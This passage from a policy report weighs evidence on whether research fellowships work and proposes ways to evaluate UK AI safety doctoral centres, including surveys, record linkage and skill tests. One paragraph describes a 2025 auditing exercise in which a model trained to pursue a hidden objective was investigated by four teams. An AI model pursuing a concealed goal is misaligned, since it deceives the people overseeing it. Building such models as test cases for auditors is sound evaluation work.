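An increase of 2.5 percentage points means one extra completed doctorate for every 40 fellowships. Each fellowship was worth $138,000 in 2021, so each extra doctorate cost about $5.5 million. The net cost to the public was lower, since someone would have had to support most of these students anyway. The effect is small because the best applicants usually find another way to do a doctorate. For the same reason, 40% may be too low a guess for the British centres, although British universities have fewer paid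 assistantships to offer.

A simpler comparison can make a fellowship look better than it is. NORC's *Employment and Professional Productivity of Graduate Research Fellowship Program Fellows (1994–2011)* (2015) reports that NSF fellows published more papers and won more grants than applicants who received honourable mentions. The evaluation used survey data from 7,014 people, according to Hoffer (2015), in *Impacts of the NSF-GRFP on Underrepresented Minorities' Educational and Early Career Outcomes*. But judges had already rated the fellows more highly, so the raw gap partly reflects the judges' ability to pick strong applicants.

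Evidence from later in researchers' careers is mixed. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2007) studied all applicants for certain US National Institutes of Health grants between 1980 and 2000, comparing those who scored just above and just below the funding cutoff. Grant winners published about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 20% for postdoctoral fellows but only 7% for established researchers.

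Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues found in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* that postdoctoral fellowships from the same agency raised the chance of winning a later research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance*, a Dutch study of grants that send new PhDs abroad for up to two years, found no significant effect on any scientific outcome. None of this research is about AI safety, but it suggests that funding makes more difference early in a career, and that even then officials should expect modest effects.

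Britain already has the records for similar studies. An evaluator could compare the 12 AI doctoral centres with the best of the 20 bids that lost in the final round. King's College London went ahead with some of its training after losing, which is direct evidence that part of a centre's work can go ahead without the grant. The AI Security Institute could follow the 41 shortlisted teams that it turned down for the Alignment Project and find out how many worked on alignment anyway. CRAC's evaluation of the conversion courses shows that officials can arrange a comparison group.

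Small numbers are a bigger obstacle. Suppose half of the 60 students at York's safety centre later work in safety, compared with 35% of 60 applicants who just missed a place. The gap of 15 percentage points could be due to chance, because the margin of error is about 17 points either way. With 600 people in each group, the margin would be less than 6 points. Centres therefore need to collect the same data in the same way, so that an evaluator can combine their results.

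### Following people for years

The main British survey of graduates records what they are doing 15 months after graduation. Hancock and Wakeling (2025), in *Scoping revisions to the Graduate Outcomes survey*, checked it against nine questions that UKRI might want to answer about its doctoral students. The survey fully covered three and partly covered four. It did not cover the other two, which were whether students had gained subject knowledge and whether they had gained research skills.

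The survey also has extra questions, about things such as placements and work with other disciplines, that only UKRI-funded graduates receive. Hancock and Wakeling recommended putting them to every doctoral graduate, which would create a comparison group at almost no cost. They also wanted a second survey five years after graduation. The first students at the 12 AI centres should finish in 2028, so they would get the existing survey in about 2030 and the later one in about 2033. The last students would not answer the later one until about 2037.

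UKRI cannot wait that long before deciding whether to fund more centres. It could use early signs, such as thesis topics and first jobs, and correct its judgement as better data arrive. In autumn 2025 its engineering council held workshops to assess progress on 18 recommendations from a 2021 review of its doctoral funding, according to UKRI's *EPSRC doctoral education review*. Workshops can quickly identify what is going wrong in a programme, but they cannot show what students would have done without it.

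Evaluators can also link existing records, which does not rely on people answering surveys. The Innovation and Research Caucus's *UK Doctoral Graduates' Contributions to Innovation* (2026) linked British doctoral theses to publications and patents. The same approach could show which AI graduates still publish on safety after five years. It would miss those whose work is confidential, so it should supplement a survey.

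### Why safety expertise is hard to measure

Safety work often succeeds by preventing harm, which makes its results hard to measure. If a tester finds a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, nobody can observe the harm it would have caused. Much of the work is also confidential. Standard job codes do not distinguish an engineer who tests a model for deception from one who improves its advertising. Earnings, which the Migration Advisory Committee used to judge talent visas, can be higher for the second engineer.

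Papers are the easiest thing to count, but the count can mislead, as the Cyber-AI Hub shows. Steer reports 25 publications by doctoral students in one place and 26 in another, and its table lists 27. Two of those are about antennas for mobile phones and one is about sediment in the Mekong River. The antenna papers date from May 2023, probably before the students' doctorates began. These three papers account for five of the table's 18 citations. They may be excellent research, but they do not show that the hub has produced experts in AI and cyber security.

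Each of the obvious measures captures something useful, and each can mislead.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on safety | New methods that anyone can use | Researchers can relabel other work as safety, and AI can now write papers quickly |
| Jobs in safety | Whether people stay in the field | A job title does not show skill, and some people would have taken the job anyway |
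| Model evaluations done | Practical experience | Ten shallow tests count for more than one thorough test |
| Standards written | Influence on how companies and regulators work | Committees take years, and it is hard to give individuals credit |
| Failures found | Direct protection for the public | The number depends on how many flaws the models have |

The number of flaws testers find is the measure closest to a safety programme's purpose, but it is ambiguous on its own. If testers find 40 serious flaws one year and 20 the next, the models may have become safer or the testers may have become worse at finding flaws. Officials can tell the difference by giving each tester a model trained to misbehave in a known way, and recording whether the tester finds the flaw and how long it takes.

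In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or its training data, did not. An evaluator who used such a test would therefore have to give every participant the same access and tools, including the same AI assistants.

A programme could give the test to its graduates and to applicants who narrowly missed a place. This would measure skill directly, without waiting for careers to develop. It would work less well for people whose expertise is in law or in judging a developer's whole safety case. They could instead review a safety case with deliberate gaps in its argument. The test would need new flaws every year, because universities would soon teach students to find the old ones.

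### Signs of a weak programme

Most programmes will never get a full evaluation. An outsider can still learn a good deal from what the government has published, and four signs should cause concern:

- **Ministers announce the same money more than once.** They did this with the £117 million for doctoral centres. The training is no worse for it, but outsiders find it harder to work out what a government has spent and what it has bought.
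- **Officials count only enrolments.** Canada's three AI institutes reported 46,621 training participants in 2023–24, including people on open online courses. They did also ask whether participants had gained new skills or knowledge, and at least 90% at each institute said yes. A short test before and after the course would be better evidence.
- **Nobody has defined safety.** A government should publish its definition before the first students enrol, when it does not yet know which wording would give the most impressive total.
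- **Nobody has paid for follow-up.** A plan to track graduates needs a named organisation, a budget and a date. Setting aside 0.5% of the £117 million would provide £585,000, or nearly £1,000 for each of 600 students, which should be enough to survey them and a comparison group several times.
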